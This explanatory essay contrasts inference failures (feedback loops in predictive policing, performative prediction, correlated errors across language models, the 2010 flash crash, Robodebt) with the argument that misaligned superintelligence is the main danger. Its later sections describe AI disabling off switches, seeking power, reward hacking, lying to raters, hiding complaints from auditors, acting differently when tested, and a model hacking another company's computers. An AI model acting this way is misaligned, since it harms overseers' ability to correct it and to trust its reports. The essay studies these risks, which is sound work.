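A feedback loop can keep a system wrong even if every record in it is accurate. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this with an urn of coloured balls. For example, a town might have one police officer and two districts, A and B, with equal crime. Wherever the officer goes, she finds a crime on one visit in ten. The urn contains a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every morning she draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If she finds a crime, she adds a ball of the same colour. Crimes in the other district go unrecorded.

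Suppose the urn starts with one ball of each colour and her first discovery happens to be in A. There are now two red balls and one black, so she goes to A two days out of three, and the next crime she records has a two in three chance of being there. The share of red balls then rises to 3/4 if the crime is in A and falls to 1/2 if it is not. On average it stays at (2/3 × 3/4) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 2/3, so the urn has no tendency to return to the true split of half and half.

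Ensign and colleagues used a known theorem about such urns to work out where the share ends up:

long-run share of red ~ Beta(red balls at the start, black balls at the start)

The *beta distribution* on the right describes a random number between 0 and 1. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every share is equally likely, so there is a 40% chance that one district will eventually get more than four fifths of the patrols. If it starts with many balls, the long-run share depends less on chance and more on the starting counts. The Oakland data that Ensign and colleagues used contained 609 past incidents in one district and 379 in another. If crime in the two districts had been equal and the urn had started from these counts, the first district's share of patrols would almost certainly have stayed within about three percentage points of 62%, and each year's records would have appeared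 to confirm the forecast.

When crime rates differ, the error grows. If the officer finds crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, the share of patrols that go to B tends towards 100%. With equal numbers of red and black balls at the start, 52.4% of new balls are black at first. This sends the officer to B slightly more often, which adds still more black balls. But the share may take a very long time to get close to 100%. The number of black balls would have to grow roughly a hundred-billion-fold before they outnumbered the red ones ten to one, which would require more crime than any town has.

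Discarding old records makes the process much faster, because the urn stays small and each new ball changes the odds more. Ensign and colleagues simulated this for the two Oakland districts by giving every ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. In runs of 1,000 days, the model moved towards sending all police to one district, although estimated drug use there justified only 56.7% of them. Adding crimes that residents had reported reduced the error but did not remove it.

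They also found a simple repair. If the officer spends 90% of her days in A, she discards 90% of the crimes she finds there and 10% of those she finds in B. If the districts have equal crime, A then supplies 0.9 × 0.1 of the potential new records and B supplies 0.1 × 0.9, so the urn can come to reflect their equal crime rates. The repair depends on officers finding crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they search people in A more aggressively, the records will still be skewed. These results also come from simulations, so they show how policing software can go wrong but don't measure how many people it has harmed.

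Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied the same problem in general. They call a prediction *performative* if it changes the outcome it is about. Companies usually respond to changing data by retraining their models, and Perdomo and colleagues asked when this settles down. Let θₜ stand for the settings of the model in round t, D(θₜ) for the distribution of cases that arises when people act on that model, and ℓ for the loss, a measure of how wrong it is. Retraining follows the rule

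θₜ₊₁ = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with cases Z drawn from D(θₜ).

The next model is the one that has the smallest average error on the data the last model helped produce.

Suppose a bank charges higher interest to customers it expects to default, and the higher payments push some of them into default. If the default rate is 5% plus half the rate the bank predicts, then a prediction of 5% leads to a default rate of 7.5%. The bank retrains its model, predicts 7.5% and sees 8.75%, and gradually approaches 10%, where its prediction matches the actual rate. If customers are more sensitive to higher payments, and the default rate is 5% plus 1.2 times the prediction, then the same initial prediction of 5% leads to default rates of 11%, 18.2% and 26.8% in successive rounds. The rate keeps climbing until the bank expects everyone to default.

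Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how far the data can shift when the model changes by a given amount, γ measures how strongly the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, and β is the upper limit on how quickly the slope of the loss can change. If the bank measures its error by the squared difference between prediction and outcome, γ and β are equal, so the condition requires ε to be below 1. The value of ε is 0.5 for the first group of customers and 1.2 for the fragile ones.

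Retraining may never settle if people's response flips suddenly. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half, and 1 otherwise, so the retrained model alternates between 1 and 0 forever. The route app in Jordan's rejoinder could similarly send everybody to one road and then to the other. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) stresses that the guarantee that retraining will settle disappears if any one of the theorem's assumptions fails. Real systems will often break at least one, though they may still settle.

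A stable model is also not necessarily a good one. The bank that settles at 10% predicts defaults accurately, but its own interest rates cause half of them. An auditor who checked only the model's accuracy would approve it.

### Predictions treated as measurements

Measurements are often expensive and model predictions are nearly free, so researchers sometimes use predictions instead. They can then underestimate the margin of error. The usual formula gives a smaller margin as the number of cases grows, but a model's systematic bias is as large in a million cases as in a hundred. The resulting estimate looks precise but is wrong, and other researchers may build on it.

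Jordan's AlphaFold example comes from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023). Cells often attach small chemical groups to a protein after making it, and biologists wanted to know whether this happens more often in the protein's floppy regions, which have no fixed shape. Laboratory data on protein structure are scarce, so an earlier team had used AlphaFold's predictions to classify hundreds of thousands of positions as floppy or not. Angelopoulos and colleagues checked this approach on 10,803 positions that also had reliable labels. Treating the predictions as data made the link between modification and floppiness look considerably stronger than it was, although the link was real.

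When prediction-powered inference, their correction, estimates an average, its margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of the model's errors ÷ n + variance of its predictions ÷ N)

where n is the number of measured cases and N the number with predictions only. Suppose that half of all positions are floppy. A model labels 10,000 positions and gets 10% wrong, calling 8% floppy that are not and missing 2% that are. A laboratory measures another 500.

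| Illustrative figures, true share 50% | Average estimate | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions treated as data | 56% | ±1.0 |
| The 500 measurements alone | 50% | ±4.4 |
| Predictions corrected with the measurements | 50% | ±2.9 |

Using the predictions alone gives the narrowest margin of error, but the estimate is off by six times that margin. Correcting the predictions with measurements gives an accurate margin that is still narrower than the one from measurements alone. In the protein study, Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 316 reliable labels to establish the link with their method and 799 without AlphaFold. The reduction was smaller in other fields. A question about health insurance required 5,569 labels with the method and 6,653 without predictions.

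They tried seven applications in all, including galaxies and deforestation in the Amazon, and in every one the margin of error around the uncorrected predictions missed the true value. They chose these examples to demonstrate their method, so the result does not mean that most research with predicted data is wrong. Researchers have since made the correction work with fewer measurements by choosing which cases to measure. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) describes earlier work by Tijana Zrnic and Emmanuel Candès that did this for the AlphaFold question and got a smaller margin than random selection would have.

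A biologist who measures only the proteins that are easy to study will calculate the wrong correction for the others, which is another case of distribution shift. Angelopoulos and colleagues extended their method to some kinds of shift, but users still need to know what has changed.

### Many models, the same mistake

A second opinion protects a patient only if the second doctor makes different mistakes. Suppose three doctors each misread one scan in ten, independently of each other. The majority will be wrong on only 2.8% of scans. If all three instead defer to the same program, and it also misreads one scan in ten, they will all give the same wrong reading on 10% of scans.

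*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the formal version of this argument to a 2021 paper by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan. They showed that adopting the same scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would, because everyone's failures coincide.

Language models from different companies still make correlated errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026),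 when several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent opinions such a panel is worth. Nine models from seven families judged, for 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. If k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation between their errors, the effective number of votes is

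k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges with a correlation (φ) of 0.391 are worth 2.18 independent votes. The limit is 1/φ, so adding more similar models would never raise this above about 2.6. Kohli's corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8. The panel got 72% of the pairs right, but would have got about 94% right if its errors had been independent. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if errors were independent.

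The right answer here was whatever most of 100 people had said. Some pairs are ambiguous, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people did not choose. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement to expect from independent models, and on which models and questions the researcher compares. Even independent judges would fail together on hard questions. Kohli tried to allow for this by grouping the pairs by how much people disagreed about them, and found that difficulty explained about 7% of the shortfall, or 13.5% with finer groups. Difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain most of the shortfall, unless the questions that are hard for models are very different from those that divide people.

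How often every model fails also depends on the format of the test. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports almost no multiple-choice questions that all 67 of its models got wrong, but some open-ended problems in mathematics and programming that none of them solved. When a question has only a few options, at least one of 67 models is likely to pick the right one by chance alone. A good way of choosing between the models' answers could help only when at least one of them is right.

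Companies increasingly use one model to check another, and shared errors weaken this check. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, looked at how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

rate of shared acceptance = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

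If two models each accept 20% of false claims, with a correlation of 0.36, they both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but improving both models so that each accepts only 15% of false claims reduces it to 6.8%. Gorbett and colleagues found something similar across 15 models. With one method of reading the models' internal states, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, shared acceptance rose slightly. A company choosing a checker should therefore care more about its accuracy than about who made it.

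Shared errors can also lead every firm to reject the same applicants. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviews its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently and at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model and job description, 75% would get none, because every firm would choose the same people.

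The last two figures overstate the harm, since some applicants may be unsuitable and rightly rejected by every firm. Firms also move down their lists when popular applicants go elsewhere, so a similar number of people may still be hired. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether shared algorithms raise the risk of systematic exclusion at all. The measurements show that language models share many of their mistakes, but the evidence that this shuts people out of work comes from a simulation.

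### Cascades

In a cascading failure, trouble in one part of a system overloads or misleads the next. Financial markets are prone to this because one trader's sale changes the price that other traders respond to, and trading programs can respond within milliseconds.

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the two main US market regulators, published a joint reconstruction that September. At 2.32 pm, with investors already nervous about Greek debt, a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its operators had set it to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

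The high volume that afternoon did not mean there were plenty of buyers, although it often does. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon tried to sell them, largely to each other. These trades raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In one 14-second stretch, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price fell more than 5% in under five minutes.

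The trouble then spread to individual shares. Many automated traders had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved too sharply, and once those systems paused, few serious offers to buy or sell remained. Some orders were filled at placeholder quotes never meant to be used, so a few shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. In more than 20,000 trades, the price differed by at least 60% from its level a few minutes earlier.

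An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange had meanwhile stopped trading in the index contracts for five seconds. Buyers returned, prices began to recover, and by three o'clock most shares were trading near their earlier values. The exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades. People still dispute how much the fund was to blame. A London trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to placing orders he meant to cancel, including some that day. But no program involved needed intelligence or goals of its own, and the fund's program followed a rule that can be stated in one sentence.

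Central banks now worry that AI could make such episodes more likely. In February 2025 Michael Barr of the US Federal Reserve warned that AI trading agents could behave like a herd and amplify market swings. That April the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that if many firms rely on the same few models or data, they may take similar positions and all sell at once under stress. This would combine the shared errors of language models with the speed of the 2010 crash. The committee also said that a trading model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it. That would be a small case of misalignment, which the rival view considers the main source of AI risk. Neither warning described a crash that AI had already caused.

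By late 2026 the Bank of England was also worried about AI as an investment. Its November Financial Stability Report, according to Reuters, called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. This risk differs from that of trading programs herding together, because if AI profits disappoint, lenders and shareholders could lose money at the same time even if every AI model works as intended.

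### Robodebt

An Australian scheme known as Robodebt, which used no machine learning, may have caused the largest well-documented harm from automated inference. From 2015 to 2019, the government looked for welfare overpayments by comparing the income recipients had reported each fortnight with their yearly income in tax records. When the two did not match, a program spread the yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights.

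Suppose a student lives on benefits and earns nothing for the first half of the tax year, then finds a job, leaves the benefit system and earns A$26,000 in the second half. The program averages her earnings to A$1,000 for every fortnight of the year. It therefore records A$1,000 of undeclared income for each of the 13 fortnights in which she truthfully reported no earnings, and the government sends her a bill. To contest it, she has to produce payslips that may be several years old. Averaging works for people with steady earnings, but people on benefits often move in and out of work, so the method was particularly unsuitable for them.

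When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, roughly one Australian in sixty. The government had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. It refunded the money and, in September 2025, agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. A Royal Commission, which reported in 2023, heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves while facing debts under the scheme.

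Robodebt supports Jordan's claim that a decision system can do great damage without containing anything intelligent. But his remedy, better records of where the numbers came from, would probably not have stopped it, because some officials already knew about the problem. The Royal Commission found that the people in charge started the scheme even though government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not comply with the law.

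### When systems simply stop

In an inference failure, a system keeps running, but the conclusions drawn from its data are wrong. Robodebt's computers ran as designed for years, and restarting them would only have produced more false debts. In a software outage, the system stops working, as when a bank's app will not open. Customers notice immediately, and engineers can end the problem by restoring the service. An outage can also cascade and cause great harm, but it does not show that anybody drew a wrong conclusion from data.

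Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had found no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage.

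AI may have contributed indirectly. Organisations were rushing to repair security flaws that AI had found, and hasty repairs can break things. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to such repairs. In that case, AI had correctly identified the flaws, and the repairs caused the damage. The November outages are therefore evidence that societies depend on fragile computer systems, but only weak evidence for the infrastructure view's claims about bad inference.

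### How much harm so far

Failures of inference are common. They have occurred in hospitals, welfare offices and research, often in systems that thousands of people had used for years before anyone checked them. The documented damage is serious but limited. The 2010 crash reversed within the hour, and Robodebt, by far the worst of these cases, wrongly billed hundreds of thousands of people in one country before a legal challenge ended it.

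These cases are a biased sample because they include only failures that somebody noticed. Robodebt's victims received a bill and could complain. A patient whose sepsis the program missed would never know that a better model could have raised an alert, and an applicant rejected by 20 firms does not learn that they all used similar software. The true harm is therefore probably larger than the documented harm, though nobody knows by how much.

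## The case that misaligned superintelligence is the main danger

None of the programs behind these failures did anything to stay in use. When lawyers challenged Robodebt, its averaging program did not hide records from the court or copy itself to other computers. People who consider misaligned superintelligence the main danger expect a sufficiently capable AI system to resist correction, and they devote much of their argument to trying to show why it would.

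Two of the argument's foundations come from *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, turned the argument into six premises and estimated a probability for each. The starkest version is MIRI's *The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has studied the subject for two decades. Its president, Nate Soares, and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky argue the same in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The versions differ in detail but share five premises:

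1. Developers are building general AI systems that plan and act in pursuit of goals.
2. Training does not reliably give these systems the goals their developers intend.
3. Whatever its goal, a system can usually achieve it better by gaining resources and by keeping people from stopping it.
4. A sufficiently capable system could do this successfully against human opposition.
5. The first serious failure may leave people no chance to try again.

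Carlsmith asks whether misaligned systems that look good enough to deploy will be much easier to build than aligned ones. He does not assume that aligned systems are impossible to build.

### Systems that plan

Carlsmith is concerned with AI systems that have three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans based on a model of the world. They can use that model to predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if they had more computing power or if somebody tried to switch them off. AlphaGo makes plans, but its model covers only the Go board. A system could have all three properties without being a superintelligence.

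In 2021 Carlsmith thought that existing AI lacked planning, strategic awareness or both, and he estimated about a 65% chance that people could build systems with both by 2070. Events since then have made it easier to accept that such systems can be built. In July 2026, for example, an OpenAI model hacked into real computers belonging to another company, Hugging Face.

MIRI argues that being able to finish long tasks is nearly the same thing as pursuing a goal. When an opponent blocks its plan, Stockfish, the top chess program, finds another and keeps playing to win. An agent that moves a factory to a new site over six months needs similar persistence, because lorries will arrive late and permits will go missing. Nobody would buy an agent that gave up at the first obstacle. But for a persistent agent, a manager who decides to halt the move is also an obstacle. MIRI claims only that such an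 agent would keep steering the world towards a particular result, not that it would have feelings or human desires.

Carlsmith is less sure that the economy will depend on such systems. Translating a document or classifying a protein does not seem to need strategic planning, and he would be substantially reassured if systems that plan turned out to have no special advantage at other tasks either.

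### Goals that nobody chose

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds, with some caveats, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. This contradicts the common objection that a very intelligent machine would know better than to harm humanity. The journalist Carl Franzen (2026), for example, in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, expects any AI powerful enough to threaten the human race to be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence. The chess program Stockfish can illustrate the thesis. If a programmer reversed its scoring, so that getting checkmated counted as the best result, it would search just as many positions for a way to lose, and a faster computer would make it better at losing.

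The thesis covers which combinations are possible, but not which ones training will produce. A language model learns its skills and its picture of human values from the same human writing, so the two may go together more often than they do in a chess program. Carlsmith and MIRI answer that a system can understand what people value without pursuing it. A good con artist, for example, understands his victims' wishes very well. The case still needs a separate argument that training tends to produce the wrong goals.

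Training can go wrong because developers reward the wrong thing, a failure of *outer alignment*. In one of Carlsmith's examples, developers wanted a program to complete a boat race and rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the course. It learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. In another, people rated a robot hand on how well it grasped an object, and it learned to appear to grasp the object without doing so. Developers can easily fix such mistakes in weak systems. Fixing them gets harder as systems find strategies that nobody anticipated, although this ability also makes the systems useful.

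An AI trained with a perfect reward may still not learn the intended goal, which is the problem of *inner alignment*. Suppose a company trains a customer service agent and rewards it only when customers are truly satisfied. In training, the satisfied customers happen to be exactly those who type "thank you". An agent that aims to satisfy customers and one that aims to collect thank-yous will earn the same rewards, so training does not favor either one. Their behavior differs only after release, when the second agent discovers that it can pay customers to type the words.

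MIRI considers inner alignment the more fundamental problem, because present methods reward behaviour and do not let developers choose or verify the goals behind it. It gives the example of evolution, which selected humans only for passing on their genes but left them with a taste for sugar and fat. That taste once led people to nutritious food and now leads them to junk food. Evolution did not foresee this or try to prevent it, whereas developers can look for such failures and change the training, as Carlsmith points out. The analogy therefore shows that this kind of failure can happen, but not how often it will.

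### Why most goals lead to power

Bostrom's argument also rests on the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones, because the same things are useful to all of them. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the most widely used AI textbook, illustrates it with the line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

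To illustrate the slogan with invented numbers, suppose a robot sent to fetch coffee will succeed 95% of the time if it keeps running, but there is a 10% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, it brings the coffee in 85.5% of cases. Disabling the switch first raises that to 95%. A planner that ranks its options only by the chance of getting coffee will therefore disable the switch, even if it has no fear of death. The same is true if the goal is to fetch tea or cure malaria. Money, computing power and backup copies also raise the chance of success for most goals.

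AI systems have already learned to take control of resources in simple settings. OpenAI trained two teams of programs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for spotting them, but both teams learned to control the blocks and ramps. Carlsmith cautions that it is unclear how much planning was involved, and nobody was trying to discourage the behaviour.

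Carlsmith argues that gaining power usually takes people great effort, which could explain why most do not seem hungry for it. Few people will devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. If he is right, people's behaviour does little to show that intelligent planners need not seek power, and the modest behaviour of an AI system with little chance of gaining power is weak evidence about what it would do with a good chance.

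Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could be false. Training might teach systems never to consider plans that involve seizing power, even if some of their other goals are wrong. He suspects that such training would be delicate, since the system would have to understand how useful power is and consistently ignore it. But he also warns that abstract words such as "planning" could mislead us at the instrumental convergence step of the argument. That step requires a system to pursue its goals with some consistency, which researchers can test in present models.

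### Winning against people

Russell uses chess to argue that humans would lose a conflict with a far more capable AI. He asks his audience to imagine the world as a larger chessboard on which machines consider more information and look further ahead than any person.

The chess analogy leaves out the starting position. Stockfish beats every grandmaster from an equal start, but a beginner who has learned one basic checkmate can beat it with a king and queen against its lone king. An AI system confined to a few monitored computers might be in a similarly bad position. MIRI answers that a superintelligence would avoid an open fight while it was weak, and would make itself indispensable or stay undetected until it could win. Companies might themselves give it much of what it lacks, since they build AI in order to use it.

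MIRI expects technology to decide such a conflict. As a minimum, it imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than humans and would do about two hundred years of thinking every week. If a new machine takes humans one year of thought and one year of physical tests, this nation would finish the thinking in under an hour but still need a year for the tests, so the project would take about half as long. MIRI concedes that tests would slow the nation down, but argues that fast thinkers could plan more carefully, run simulations and work with microscopic machines or organisms, which take less time to test. How much this would help depends on biology and engineering.

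Deterrence limits some human conflicts, but *AI Survival Stories* points out that it depends on each side being able to hurt the other. People may be unable to threaten a vastly more powerful AI. Franzen hopes that comparably powerful AI systems on humanity's side would fight back. That could work, but only if at least some developers had solved the training problem and aligned those systems.

### No second attempt

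Developers make current AI models behave by letting them fail, correcting them and trying again. MIRI argues that this will stop working once a failure could kill the people who would correct it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers cannot bring back for repairs.

Practice on weaker systems might not help enough, because they have no real opportunity to take over. MIRI compares testing them to judging whether a man would abuse political power by watching him play a board game while he knows he is being observed. Systems with good and bad goals could both behave well until they had a real opportunity to take over.

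This premise is easier to defend if AI improves very suddenly. After MIRI reposted *The Problem* on the forum LessWrong in August 2025, a commenter objected that its overall view effectively relies on very fast progress. If progress is slower, people may see dangerous behaviour in systems that are still too weak to overpower them, though there is separate disagreement about whether they would then manage to correct it.

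### A danger that better statistics would not remove

A misaligned system may predict accurately. Carlsmith compares it to an employee who steals from the company rather than one who gives a bad presentation.

Error bars would improve the presentation, but they would also help a misaligned agent. The agent that closes customer complaints unread might estimate a 30% chance that next month's audit will expose it, and a 5% chance if it moves the complaints to an archive that auditors rarely open. If its estimates are well calibrated, it hides the complaints more effectively. A provenance record would also help it by showing which of its information about the auditors is out of date. Everything Jordan wants a decision system to know about its own uncertainty would make this agent more competent without changing its goal.

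Proponents of the agentic case therefore regard this danger as different in kind from the ultrasound clinic's. The clinic harmed patients because its picture of the world was wrong, and correcting it would have ended the harm. A misaligned superintelligence would be dangerous because it understood the world accurately. Carlsmith adds that ordinary accidents are passive. Nuclear contamination, for example, is hard to clean up, but it does not try to spread or outwit the people cleaning it up.

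Carlsmith also thinks that unintended behaviour is much less likely to reach an existential scale if the system does not seek power. One of his examples is a misaligned program that, during certain storms, sends electricity to only one of two towns. This could be very harmful, but the program does not resist when engineers take over the grid. He finds it hard to see why people would fail to notice and correct such problems in time. Robodebt is a reason to be less confident that they would, since officials kept it going for years despite a legal warning.

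### Where better inference could still help

Some premises of the agentic case concern conclusions that people draw, and better inference could make those more accurate.

People who rate an AI system's work have to infer whether it did what they wanted. Cold Takes' *Why Would AI Aim to Defeat Humanity* warns that misinformed raters will sometimes reward deception and punish honesty. For example, an honest report of failure might score 0.2 points, while a false report of success scores one point if the rater believes it and zero otherwise. If raters believe 30% of false reports, lying scores 0.3 points on average, so training favours it. If better checks cut this to 10%, lying scores only 0.1 and training favours honesty. This works as long as raters can check the results, but MIRI expects it to fail once AI systems propose solutions that people cannot understand.

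When safety testers conclude from a system's good behaviour in tests that it will behave well with real power, they apply a result from one setting to another, as the ultrasound clinic did. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises as claims that evidence can bear on. One of these is that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Such a system could deliberately behave differently in the two settings. Testers who recorded where their evidence came from would at least report a wider margin of error. This would not make the system safer, but it could stop people from trusting it too soon, and a company might delay a release as a result.

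Uncertainty could also be part of the goal itself. Russell has proposed building AI systems that aim to do what people want, start out unsure what that is, and treat people's behaviour as evidence of it. If such a robot is fetching coffee and its owner reaches for the off switch, this suggests that she no longer wants the coffee or that something has gone wrong. Letting her switch it off then serves the robot's aim. This uncertainty, which is something like an error bar, does reduce the danger, but only if developers can first give the robot the aim of doing what people want. The agentic case holds that they cannot do so reliably.

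### What the probabilities rest on

Carlsmith's estimate has the clearest derivation. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. He reached the 2021 figure by multiplying the probabilities of six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. He gave the first premise 65%, so the product of the other five was about 8%, the same as if each were 60%. Raising each of those five from 60% to 69% would double the final estimate to about 10%. Few people can tell whether their confidence in a claim about future AI is 60% or 69%, so an estimate made this way has limited precision even if every premise is clear.

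In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (*TIME*, 3 October 2026), Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50%. He thinks what people do over the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. He says he is not claiming precision. The figure reflects his view that several fundamental debates about AI are unresolved and will stay so until it is too late to change course.

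He also argues that an AI system would need only four kinds of skill to kill everyone, which *Media Monitor* (2026) lists as hacking, persuasion, concealing its thoughts, and planning and coordination among agents. He thinks AI companies deliberately train for very similar skills. This supports the premise that a capable system could win, but is weaker evidence that it would try. An unresolved debate also does not make both outcomes equally likely. MIRI gives the example of someone who thinks he has a 50% chance of winning the lottery because he will either win or lose.

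MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not act aggressively and soon. They argue that most goals an AI could have would be very bad for humans, so not knowing which one it will have is no reason for reassurance. This argument is strong if training produces goals almost at random, but weaker if training reliably gets systems close to what developers intended. People disagree about how close would be close enough.

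Evan Hubinger gave his figure of more than 10% as a personal belief, and the closest he came to giving a reason was to cite Anthropic's lack of a plan for aligning a superintelligence. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Amanda Shendruk (2026) objects that such numbers sound scientific but have no data behind them, and in *The problem with P(doom)*, Tim Harford (2026) mocks the practice as making up a number. Geoffrey Hinton's statements give these critics some support, since he told the *Financial Times* that 10% within twenty years would be a reasonable figure to give governments, but said in April 2024 that he actually thought the risk was more than 50%.

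By the standards of the infrastructure view, these numbers are poorly sourced and have no error bars. They measure how worried some well-informed people are, and little else. But the lack of a reliable figure is not evidence that the risk is small, and anyone who confidently puts it near zero also needs reasons.

### Gowers looks again

The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, came to the question as an outsider. Jacob Tsimerman, who received the same medal in 2026 and then announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety, invited him to advise a new Mathematical AI Safety Institute. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), Gowers writes that he accepted because he did not know how worried he ought to be. Until recently he had worried more about climate change, and he had avoided the subject of AI risk partly because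 he feared he would feel obliged to act if the argument convinced him.

He used to think the weakest step was the idea that an AI would want anything. When he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025, his main objection was that an AI could not want to kill everyone unless it had wants in the first place. He now counts his earlier objections among what he calls "layer-1" arguments, the ones that come to mind first and already have standard replies. He thinks that people who dismiss the risk for such reasons should at least learn the replies and find answers to them.

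The usual reply to the objection that AI systems don't want anything is that Stockfish beats people at chess without wanting anything in the human sense. A sceptic can answer that programmers wrote Stockfish's goal into it and that it acts only on a chessboard, whereas nobody writes a goal into a language model. MIRI would respond that any system able to complete long and difficult tasks has to keep pursuing something. The disagreement then shifts from the word "want" to how steadily AI systems pursue goals when they meet obstacles, which experiments can test.

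Gowers read Yudkowsky and Soares's book within a day and found it better than he had expected, but he says he is far too uncertain to recommend a particular view of the risk. His shift is some evidence for the argument, because he had a personal reason to resist it and took it more seriously after studying it. But much of what he read came from people who were already convinced, and another mathematician who had turned to AI safety gave him the book. His change of mind is good evidence that the quickest objections fail, but much weaker evidence that the five premises are true.

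## Structural and gradual accounts of catastrophe

Several writers describe how humanity could die out or permanently lose power through steps that each look ordinary, without any single machine taking over. Some trace the danger to incentives that push sensible people into dangerous choices. Others describe damage that accumulates until society cannot absorb another shock, or institutions that gradually stop needing people. If any of these accounts is correct, failing systems could cause an existential catastrophe by themselves, and the case for the infrastructure view would not depend only on present harm.

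### Accidents, misuse and structure

In 2019 most discussions of AI risk divided it into misuse and accidents. In *misuse*, somebody uses AI to do harm, for instance by spreading fake videos before an election. In an *accident*, an AI system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm. They added *structural risk*, which arises when a technology changes incentives and institutions in a dangerous way, even if no single accident or misuse causes the harm.

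Their historical example is the European railway system in 1914. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them, but the timetables interlocked, so a government that mobilised its army had to do so quickly and completely or not at all. On one interpretation, which historians still dispute, this constraint helped turn a crisis in which many governments were acting defensively into a world war.

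One way to recognise a structural risk is to ask how much would change if one person had behaved better. Catching a fraudster prevents the fraud, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that in many other situations, changing one person's behaviour would leave the danger about the same. They compare these situations to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

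AI could create this kind of pressure between nuclear powers. A country with missile submarines hidden at sea can wait out a crisis because it knows that some of them would survive an attack and could strike back. If its leaders come to suspect that a rival's software can find every submarine, waiting seems to risk the whole arsenal, so even leaders who only want to defend their country have a reason to strike first. The rival can work this out too, and so has a reason to strike even sooner. The software need not malfunction or take any part in the fighting for this to happen, and the suspicion alone can create the pressure even if no such software exists.

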